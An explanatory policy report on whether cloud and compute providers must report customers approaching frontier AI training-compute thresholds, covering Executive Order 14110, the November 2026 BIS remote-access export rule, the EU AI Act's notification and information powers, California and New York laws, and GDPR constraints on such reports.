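# Reporting by cloud and compute providers on customers nearing frontier AI training thresholds, and the data protection limits on those reports

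## Why ask a cloud provider about its customers' AI training?

Training a frontier AI model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Many of the companies that build these models rent the chips from cloud providers. Since 2023, researchers and some governments have proposed that these providers tell a public authority when a customer is about to train a very large model.

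A compute provider rents out computing power, either as a cloud service or as a dedicated cluster (a group of linked machines that can work on one job). The provider would send the authority a customer report, which would contain the customer's identity, how much computing power it uses, and perhaps what it uses it for. The reporting period would consist of the set interval each report covers and the deadline for submitting it.

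Governments can also require developers to notify them of their own models, or compute providers to declare the hardware they own. These duties are distinct from customer reporting, but the three often appear together, as they did in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the order's reporting provisions. Developers had to report the training of very large models, owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' existence and location, and compute providers were to report foreign customers who trained a very large model on their machines.

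### Training compute and the two thresholds

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and multiplying it by time gives the total FLOP. A training threshold is an amount of training compute at which a legal duty starts.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk and brings extra obligations. The Commission can change this threshold. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 used a threshold ten times as high, 10^26 FLOP, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats that figure as the standard trigger for additional scrutiny.

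Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100s (a leading AI chip when they wrote) running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That looks a bit high, since the H100's 16-bit peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second gives a figure closer to 40,000 chips. An order of either size is large enough for a provider's sales department to notice.

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Compute, the number of operations used in training, is available earlier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons to use it: there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the people who run the data centre may be able to check it from outside. The idea of customer reports comes from the third reason.

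Training compute is widely seen as an imperfect proxy. The AI Act itself calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (European Commission, *Recital 111*). The California report lists more problems. Better algorithms get the same capability out of less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute. Training compute also tells you little about how many people will use a model, and developers now spend a growing share of their compute on inference (running the finished model), which the threshold does not count. The report concludes that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as an inexpensive first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches nearly the same conclusion, finding thresholds useful for pre-screening but noting that they leave everything after training uncovered.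 *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers would avoid compute thresholds altogether, while others would keep them only alongside closer measures of risk.

Training compute is a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, and customer reports can tolerate more error in it than most of its other uses can. If a report flags a harmless training run, an official only has to make a follow-up call. Missing a dangerous model is the greater concern. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that the approach depends on advanced models needing large, monitored clusters to train and on models below the threshold not being dangerous. If either condition fails, a dangerous model can be trained without any provider having anything to report.

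### What a provider already knows

Developers mostly rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies processors, storage and networking and the customer runs its own software on them. A small customer may rent machines on demand and pay by the hour or second. Large developers reserve capacity for much longer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI rents mostly on long-term contracts and keeps the same chips in its fleet for several years.

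A cloud provider can learn about a customer's computing plans from the order itself, without inspecting any machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that the customer generally has to specify the type of cluster and how the chips connect to one another, and that the contract often fixes the total amount of compute as well. Providers then bill by the chip-hour, which lets them calculate an upper limit on the FLOP a customer could have used.

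Heim and colleagues used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small firms to study what information providers hold. Account records include names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and sometimes government identity documents. Providers also track power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters running properly, and some record how heavily individual chips are used. Providers generally don't see customers' code or data, and they design their services to prevent such access.

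The provider knows that a customer could train a model of a given size, but not whether it is doing so, because a big cluster may just as well be serving an existing model to millions of users. Customers can state their purpose when they sign up, but Egan and Heim concede that providers will find such statements hard to verify.

### The case for asking the provider

A cloud provider has its own billing records of how many chips a customer had and for how long. The customer can lie about its name or its plans, but it will find those records difficult or impossible to alter. The EU and the US have both asked developers to report on themselves instead. According to Heim and colleagues, this makes governments depend on companies with a growing incentive to distort what they report, and neither the AI Act nor the executive order included a practical way to check those reports.

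Suppose a developer tells the authority that its new model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but its cloud provider's bills show that it bought enough computing time for 3 × 10^25. The authority can then ask what the rest of that time was used for, which it would not have known to ask without the bills. The gap doesn't prove that the notification was false, since the developer may have trained several smaller models or used most of the time for inference.

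Another reason to ask providers is that an authority could cover much of the world's AI compute by talking to a handful of firms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of the rest belongs to other sizeable firms, and there are at least dozens of newer AI-focused clouds, of which Epoch AI counts CoreWeave as the largest. The reports would also concern few customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* says that only a few companies are capable of frontier training runs, and that each does one or two a year.

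Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on banking. Banks carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and who owns it, and they report certain customers and transactions to the government. Under the scheme, a provider would track each large customer's cumulative compute use, start the checks before the customer reached the threshold, and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile.

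The banking precedent only partly supports reporting by cloud providers, as Egan and Heim's own account shows. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people split them into smaller ones. A developer could likewise spread its work over several providers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this also makes it harder to recognise the work as training. Providers could share information with each other, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can disclose. The precedent also suggests that reporting rules need enforcement. For over a decade after the US rules came in, regulators did not enforce them and compliance was low; reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

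### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues still give the fullest account of what providers might do, and they describe four roles. As *securers*, providers protect the model and the data centre against theft and sabotage. As *record keepers*, they keep data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model back to its maker after an incident. As *verifiers*, they check that a customer is who it claims to be, or that its use of the machines fits what it told the government. As *enforcers*, they cut off or limit a customer that breaks the rules.

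Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate step from the four. They think that in many cases a provider should hand over its records only when existing law requires it, for example under a warrant. The provider would report proactively in cases such as a very large training run. They also mention a narrower option, in which a provider reports only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

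This proposal dates from early 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was in force and the US Commerce Department had just published draft rules for cloud companies. It was presented as a conceptual model, not a blueprint ready for implementation. The order is no longer in force, but the idea survives in later versions, some of which would require much more reporting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud companies calculate each customer's total compute from billing records and submit the list twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The list would include customers who are not suspected of anything.

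### Developers that train on their own hardware

A duty to report on customers does not cover several leading developers, because they belong to companies that own the chips and so are not customers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five large American developers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

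| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
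| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) give OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, about 48% of the total. Customer reports would miss most of the rest. The 48% is approximate because the ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind alone could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5 million. The estimates also cover all the compute a developer uses, including inference and experiments, so they are only a rough guide to who runs the largest training runs. They do not yet include the leading Chinese developers.

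Despite this gap, cloud providers' records could help authorities find lesser-known developers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), those five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the rest goes to smaller developers, many of whom presumably rent it. Authorities already know that Google trains large models, but they might well need a cloud provider's billing records to learn that an unfamiliar company has just reserved 20,000 chips.

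Which compute is rented and which is owned also changes quickly. In 2025 xAI owned the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and had no customer there to report on. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of it, some 300,000 H100-equivalents, so a customer report could now cover it. Developers may also move from renting to owning, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been interested in buying their own chips.

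The standard reply to the objection that customer reports miss in-house training is to place a parallel duty on companies that use their own compute. Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that large technology companies might monitor and keep records of their internal compute use in line with the know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, but left the details to further research. Heim and colleagues argue more firmly that a company should not escape the duty by calling its use "internal" or by failing to name itself as a customer.

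A parallel duty closes the gap in coverage, but it does not restore the independent record that was the best reason for asking a provider. When Google's data-centre division reports on Google DeepMind, both the provider's report and the developer's come from the same company. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where provider and developer are the same firm or close partners. They count OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon among the close partnerships, so the warning also covers some rented clusters. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for compute providers. The parallel duty is still worth having, but it is a form of self-reporting, and an authority would need inspectors to get the evidence that an independent provider's invoices supply more cheaply.

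### The GDPR in brief

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also relays an objection from earlier critics that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with privacy law. In the EU, that chiefly means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It protects personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A controller decides why and how to use such data, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf. A compute provider is commonly a controller for its own account and billing records and a processor for any personal data its customers store on its machines. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule bars an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose from using them for an incompatible one. This matters when a provider gathers identity documents to open an account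 and a government later wants them for AI oversight. Heim and colleagues expect the difficulty to be modest, because frontier customers are companies and the GDPR protects people. But the KYC file that Egan and Heim sketch for such a company includes the dates of birth and home addresses of its key personnel and owners.

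## Does any law now require these reports?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a compute provider to report a customer for nearing a frontier training threshold. Laws in both places require developers to report on themselves. An American export rule from November 2026 does require data centres abroad to find out who owns their customers, but it applies based on where a customer has its headquarters and how much capacity it rents, regardless of the size of its training runs.

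| Legal text | Who must act | What sets off the duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, on developers | Developer | Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, on clusters | Owner of the cluster | A peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, on foreign customers | US compute provider | A foreign customer training a very large model | Never took effect |
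| BIS rule on remote access | Chip supplier or foreign data centre | A company from China or another restricted country getting more than 12,000,000 TPP | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer | Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Training a very large model | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

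### What became of Executive Order 14110

The US government came closest to requiring reports on cloud customers in Executive Order 14110, but no cloud company ever had to file one. For its rules on developers and cluster owners, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order's threshold for clusters, 10^20 FLOP per second, is roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s.

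For cloud companies, the order only required the Commerce Department to propose regulations on reporting foreign customers' training runs. Commerce published a draft in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the administration changed.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. The revocation ended the developers' and cluster owners' duties and removed the instruction on which the draft's training reports were based. It did not affect Order 13984, which Trump had signed in January 2021. That order concerns identity checks on foreign cloud customers, as a defence against cyberattacks, and has no training threshold.

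### The November 2026 export rule

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions did much less to limit renting them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of the chips, and data centres there supplied computing time to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy them.

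The government responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency is still taking comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the last day for comments, so the details could still change.

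Under the rule, a company needs a licence from BIS to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will later give, certain customers access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country in BIS's Country Group D:5. That group is made up of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides each application case by case.

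TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip performance used in US export controls. It is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing the news site TechCrunch.

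That is a small cluster by frontier standards. At 34% of peak speed, the rate Heim and colleagues assumed, 750 H100s would produce about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. They would need about 15 months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than twelve years to reach 10^26.

A Chinese company training a frontier model in a normal length of time would therefore exceed the BIS limit many times over. Many Chinese companies that are not training frontier models would exceed it too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low". It says the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme that BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order.

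TPP also measures a cluster's capacity, not how it is used. A Chinese retailer that rents 1,000 H100s abroad to run a customer-service chatbot exceeds the limit without training anything, while the rule does not cover a French company that rents 100,000 of them to train the largest model in the world. Bureau of Industry and Security officials justify the control by citing the computing power needed for "training or running" advanced models, so they evidently did not intend to single out training.

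The licence requirement does not apply where the customer uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop. The definition of such a system excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

#### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips between them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centres as separate sites whose network connections let them operate as a single pooled resource. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest.

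This deals with part of the splitting problem that Egan and Heim took from banking, but probably not all of it. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers would seem to stay under the limit at each, since the sites share no workloads. But it would also have a much worse cluster for training a single large model, which may offer some protection.

The rule also covers computing power supplied for a restricted company through somebody else. Suppose a software firm in Singapore, with no Chinese owner, rents 2,000 chips to train a model for a client in Shanghai. According to Holland & Knight, a supplier that has reason to know of this arrangement needs a licence, just as if the Shanghai company had rented the chips itself.

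This is the only case where the trigger depends directly on training, and it is hard to enforce. The data centre seldom sees what its customer runs, let alone for whom. BIS can expect the data centre to ask and can treat a suspicious answer as a warning sign, but the data centre has little to check the answer against.

#### What the data centre has to find out

A chip supplier that wants to show it did not know of a forbidden use must obtain and record information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight notes that the checks cover control as well as ownership, so identifying a customer's registered parent may not be enough.

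A data centre might refuse to answer, perhaps because its contracts promise confidentiality. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Holland & Knight and WilmerHale go further, saying that BIS will presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The difference could matter a lot in an enforcement case, but either way a careful supplier will not ship servers to the data centre.

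This gives data centres a strong commercial reason to investigate their customers, but the information goes to the chip supplier in the first instance. The supplier keeps it on file, and the general diligence duty does not make anyone send BIS a list of customers. (European data centres that answer such questions have the GDPR to consider, a matter for a later section.)

The duties also continue after delivery. If a data centre that already has the chips takes on a restricted customer above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence for it. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and to those with American owners. Data centres that were already supplying such customers with a "significant volume" of computing power have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain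 a licence. BIS has not defined "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that it includes anything above 12,000,000 TPP.

All of this concerns data centres outside the United States. An American data centre that rents the same chips to the same Chinese company does not export any hardware, and the new control does not seem to apply to it. By contrast, the lapsed 2024 draft dealt with American providers and their foreign customers.

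### What BIS will learn about customers

Nobody has to file a general customer report, but BIS will learn about some customers through licence applications. An operator that applies for a licence to serve a Chinese company will in practice have to tell BIS about that company. The application resembles a customer report in content, but the operator files it to get permission, and an operator with no restricted customers files nothing.

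A supplier must also tell BIS about an arrangement before relying on the exemption for recommender systems, which means reporting what the customer uses the computing power for. This is the clearest duty in the rule to report a customer's use of compute, even though it applies to customers who are not training or running the models that worry the government.

#### The monthly reports

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Recipients owned by American companies are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports on the shipments.

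According to the National Law Review, each report must identify the parties to the transaction, their ultimate parents, any additional end users and the final destination. It must also give the product's name, stock number, export classification and total processing performance (TPP), as well as the quantity and transaction date.

The law firms disagree about who files these reports. Katten says the American recipients do. WilmerHale, A&O Shearman and Morrison Foerster put the duty on the exporter or other supplier, and they are probably right, since sellers and shippers also file most of the older reports in the same part of the regulations.

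Suppose an American cloud company orders 5,000 chips for a new data centre in Malaysia. The supplier tells BIS who bought the chips, who owns the buyer, where the chips went and how fast they are. The report is about the cloud company and does not have to mention the developers who will rent the chips. It would help BIS work out how much hardware the cloud company has, but not who trains what on it.

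It is somewhat unclear whether "additional end users" includes tenants. BIS calls a company that rents computing capacity a "remote end user" elsewhere in the rule's explanatory text, in a passage quoted by Holland & Knight. A cautious supplier who knew that one tenant had reserved a whole site might therefore name the tenant. But the required contents do not include how many chip-hours a tenant uses or what it trains.

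The Bureau of Industry and Security has a closer model for a customer report elsewhere in its regulations. As of March 2026, *Part 743* required factories that make advanced chips for certain "authorized" chip designers to send regular reports about those designers. Each report contained the designer's name and address, a completed know-your-customer form and the quantity of each chip sold.

The factories had to file whether or not they suspected anything, except on designers that BIS had separately approved. Researchers have proposed a very similar customer report, in which a cloud company would report the chip-hours it rents to an AI developer, much as a factory reported the chips it sold to a designer. The comparison suggests that the paperwork is manageable, but full coverage may be harder to achieve because far more companies rent out advanced chips than make them.

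Outside the US and the EU, Malaysia may soon require its own disclosures. According to The Vanguard USA, the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Such a duty would concern the provider's hardware, and an authority would need further information to link it to any customer.

### Did BIS have the power to make the rule?

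The rule might not survive a legal challenge in its present form. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave BIS powers over exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out a chip doesn't move it anywhere. BIS used to advise that the "service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale considers the new rule a significant exception to that widely cited advice, and doubts whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

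The history of the Remote Access Security Act supports the doubt. The bill would extend the 2018 Act to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. BIS urged Congress to pass it, apparently because BIS thought it needed the change, according to WilmerHale. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. If it does not pass both chambers before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again.

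BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips. Export law has long let the agency restrict what people do with American goods after export, and the rule treats a change in a data centre's customers as a change in the use of the chips installed there. BIS describes the control as a logical extension of existing ones.

BIS also argues that part of this is not new. A rule from October 2023 already required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says these words always covered a data centre abroad if such a company was its exclusive or primary remote user, with "primary" meaning that the company used more than half of the computing power. BIS invites companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* makes fun of this claim, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

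The argument seems strongest for new shipments. If a supplier knows that a Chinese company will use the 2,000 chips it is delivering to a data centre, a licence requirement on the sale looks like an ordinary export control. The argument seems weakest for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and only wants to keep an existing customer. WilmerHale observes that BIS has not identified which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. The stated consequence of going without one is that the data centre may "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS is relying on its control over the next delivery of chips.

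*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the agency to act. (The government now uses "super intelligence" in official texts to mean "artificial intelligence".) WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

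These doubts matter for customer reports because export law would be a convenient basis for requiring them. BIS already has staff, forms and a list of chip suppliers. But a duty to report an American developer that rents an American cluster would involve no export, so it would probably need its own statute or the Defense Production Act, which the 2023 order used to require reports from developers.

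### The EU asks the developer

The AI Act does not require a cloud company that only rents out machines to report its customers' training runs. Such a company is not a "provider" under the Act, which uses that term for the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

The duty to notify lies with the developer. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting Article 51's condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The developer has to include the information that shows this, and may argue that the model does not present systemic risks despite its size. If the developer does not notify the Commission and the Commission finds out some other way, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk.

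One way the Commission could learn about a model is through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

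An alert can therefore give the Commission a reason to look at a developer that has not submitted a notification. The panel might notice, for example, that a published model performs far better than its stated size suggests. But Article 90 does not let the panel demand a cloud company's records. Before volunteering them, a cloud company would have to consider its contract with the customer and, if the records identify people, the GDPR.

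The Commission's power to request information under Article 91 also applies to the developer. The Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, along with any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It can also request information on the scientific panel's behalf if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work. A developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

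The developer in the earlier example had cloud bills showing far more computing time than its declared training run needed. The documentation must state how much compute the training took, and the Commission could presumably ask for the bills as further information, but they would come from the company whose figures it was checking. The threat of a fine discourages forgery, but a developer with accounts at three cloud companies could hand over the bills from only two, and the Commission has no power under Article 91 to request the missing bills from the third.

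Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models as well as renting out computing power, so the Commission can question them under Article 91, but only about their own models. It cannot use a request about a Microsoft model to obtain the records of Microsoft's cloud customers.

Two newer EU measures do not appear to change the legal position. The AI omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's original proposal for it did not change the duty to notify or the powers in Articles 90 and 91. The Cloud and AI Development Act is still only a proposal. Its main aims are to expand Europe's data-centre capacity and to set conditions for the cloud services that public bodies buy, and reporting on customers' training runs does not seem to be one of them. It would be a natural place for the European Parliament or national governments to add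 a reporting duty, since it already deals with cloud companies.

### American state laws

The leading state laws on frontier AI also bind developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Such a developer must publish information about its new models and report serious safety incidents to a state office, and the largest ones must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act also places its safety and reporting duties on large developers, and Illinois's SB 315 appears to do the same. A cloud company that trains its own frontier models can fall under these laws as a developer, but none of them seems to require it to report a customer.

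California came close to regulating compute providers in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would have given those records to the state's Attorney General only on request. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and the legislature left the duties on cluster operators out of its later bill, SB 53.

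## What would the proposed rules have made providers disclose?

Four proposals from 2023 and 2024 differed widely in what companies would have had to report about customers, and none became law. A Commerce Department draft would have made cloud companies report every foreign customer they knew to be training a large enough model. A second Commerce draft, easily confused with the first, covered only a company's own models and machines. California's SB 1047 would have made cluster operators keep records and hand them over on request. Egan and Heim's proposed scheme would have made providers report only high-risk customers.

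### The January 2024 draft for cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out two presidential orders, the 2021 order on identity checks and the 2023 order on AI. The draft applied to every American company that sold infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including resellers, but not to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

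#### Identity checks and foreign resellers

The proposed rules would have required each provider to have a written Customer Identification Program. The provider would first have had to establish whether a new customer and its beneficial owners were American. If they all were, its duties would have ended there. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or had "substantial control" over it. The provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's or owner's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to run the account, then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Commerce left out national identification numbers because commenters had persuaded it that checking them was unnecessary and too burdensome.

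These checks would have applied both to a foreign student renting one server and to a foreign AI company, but providers would generally have kept the files. They would have sent Commerce an annual certification describing their procedures, including their tools for detecting a large training run. The certification would also have given the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and some details of any foreign accounts the provider had failed to verify.

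Foreign resellers buy American computing capacity and sell it on, so the American provider may never deal with the final customer. Under the draft, the provider could keep a reseller only if it ran an equivalent identification programme. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Resellers would also have to report large training runs to the American provider, which would pass the reports on to Commerce.

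Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if it had a good programme against abuse of its services, but could not exempt anyone from the reports on AI training.

#### What set off a report

A provider would have had to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a deal by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could be used in malicious cyber activity.

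The word "foreign" in the proposed rules would have excluded most frontier AI training from reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so their cloud providers would not have had to report their training runs unless the work was for someone abroad. But a provider could have had to report a French developer renting a much smaller cluster.

The reference to cyber activity did little to narrow the duty. The listed uses included social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), finding software flaws and generating disinformation, and almost any capable language model can help with at least one of these. The real limit was to come from technical conditions that Commerce would publish later. The draft text referred to the conditions for "dual-use foundation models" in the 2023 order but set no numerical threshold of its own. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS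 Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that without narrow technical limits the definition could cover any sufficiently large model. Commerce had asked for comments on this point.

"Could result" is also wide. Taken literally, it might cover a foreign bank that rents an enormous cluster to run a finished model, since the same machines could train one. But all four examples in the draft involve an actual plan to train:

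- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a large enough model on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign developer, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe the developer will spend them on such a model.
- An American company is training a smaller model for a foreign client and learns along the way that the model will meet the conditions after all.
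- An American company trains such a model for a foreign client on machines housed in somebody else's building. The company has to report, and the building's owner does not.

"Knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in export law. A provider did not have to inspect its customers' work, but an official could infer knowledge if the provider consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided them, for example by refusing to ask an obvious question. Commerce also asked which warning signs, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model. If it had chosen order size as one of them, the duty to report would have depended almost entirely on how much computing capacity the customer ordered.

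#### What the report had to contain

The draft's introduction describes the report as disclosing the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, but the description in the rule text is considerably longer.

| Item | What the provider had to give |
|---|---|
| Name | A person's full legal name, or a company's name and every other name it has traded under; the ultimate beneficial owner, if different |
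| Address | A person's home or business address, or a company's principal places of business and the location the training request came from |
| Legal status and owners | The jurisdiction under whose law a company is organised; the names of its beneficial owners |
| Payment | Credit card, account, customer and transaction numbers; any virtual currency wallet; any other source of payment |
| Contact details | Email address and telephone number |
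| Access records | IP addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access |
| Size of the run | Estimated number of operations |
| Dates | Expected start and completion |
| Training practices | Information on how the customer trains, including the type of AI chip it mainly uses |
| Protection of the model | Policies for storing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and limiting access to them |
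| Past breaches | Security or insider incidents in the last four years that led to unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or to other major damage |

A provider could fill in the first six rows largely from its account records. It could estimate the size of the run from the order, though the customer would have a more accurate figure. It would have to ask the customer for the information in the last two rows, because a cloud company generally doesn't know how its customer guards a model or whether an employee stole one three years ago. The provider would then have to certify to Commerce that the report was "true, correct, and complete". Deliberate violations could bring criminal penalties, so providers would probably have insisted on written assurances from their customers.

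The access records may be the most intrusive item. If 200 engineers at a developer log in every day, a list of each access with its time and IP address is a fairly detailed record of when and where they work, but Commerce would learn very little about the model from it. The required items did not include the model's purpose or the results of any safety tests, although Commerce could ask for more information after the first report.

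#### Objections and costs

Commerce published its answers to 21 comments along with the draft, but the commenters were responding to a 2021 notice, issued before anyone had proposed the AI reports. Some of them thought identity checks would fail because malicious actors know how to get around them. Commerce recorded this objection without answering it directly. The objection seems stronger for ordinary hacking than for frontier training. A hacker can rent a small server with a stolen card, while Egan and Heim point out that an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiations with a sales team. A shell company could still hide who is behind such an order.

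Other commenters feared that Commerce's proposed power to restrict accounts from particular countries would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. Commerce replied that it had tried to keep costs down, and the draft required it to consider any competitive disadvantage before using the power. Several commenters raised the GDPR. Commerce said it had tried to make the rules consistent with national and international obligations, either because the information was not protected or because an exemption applied, but it did not name the exemptions.

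The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, later objected to the measures in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but found "multiple deficiencies" in the measures and expected them to be ineffective.

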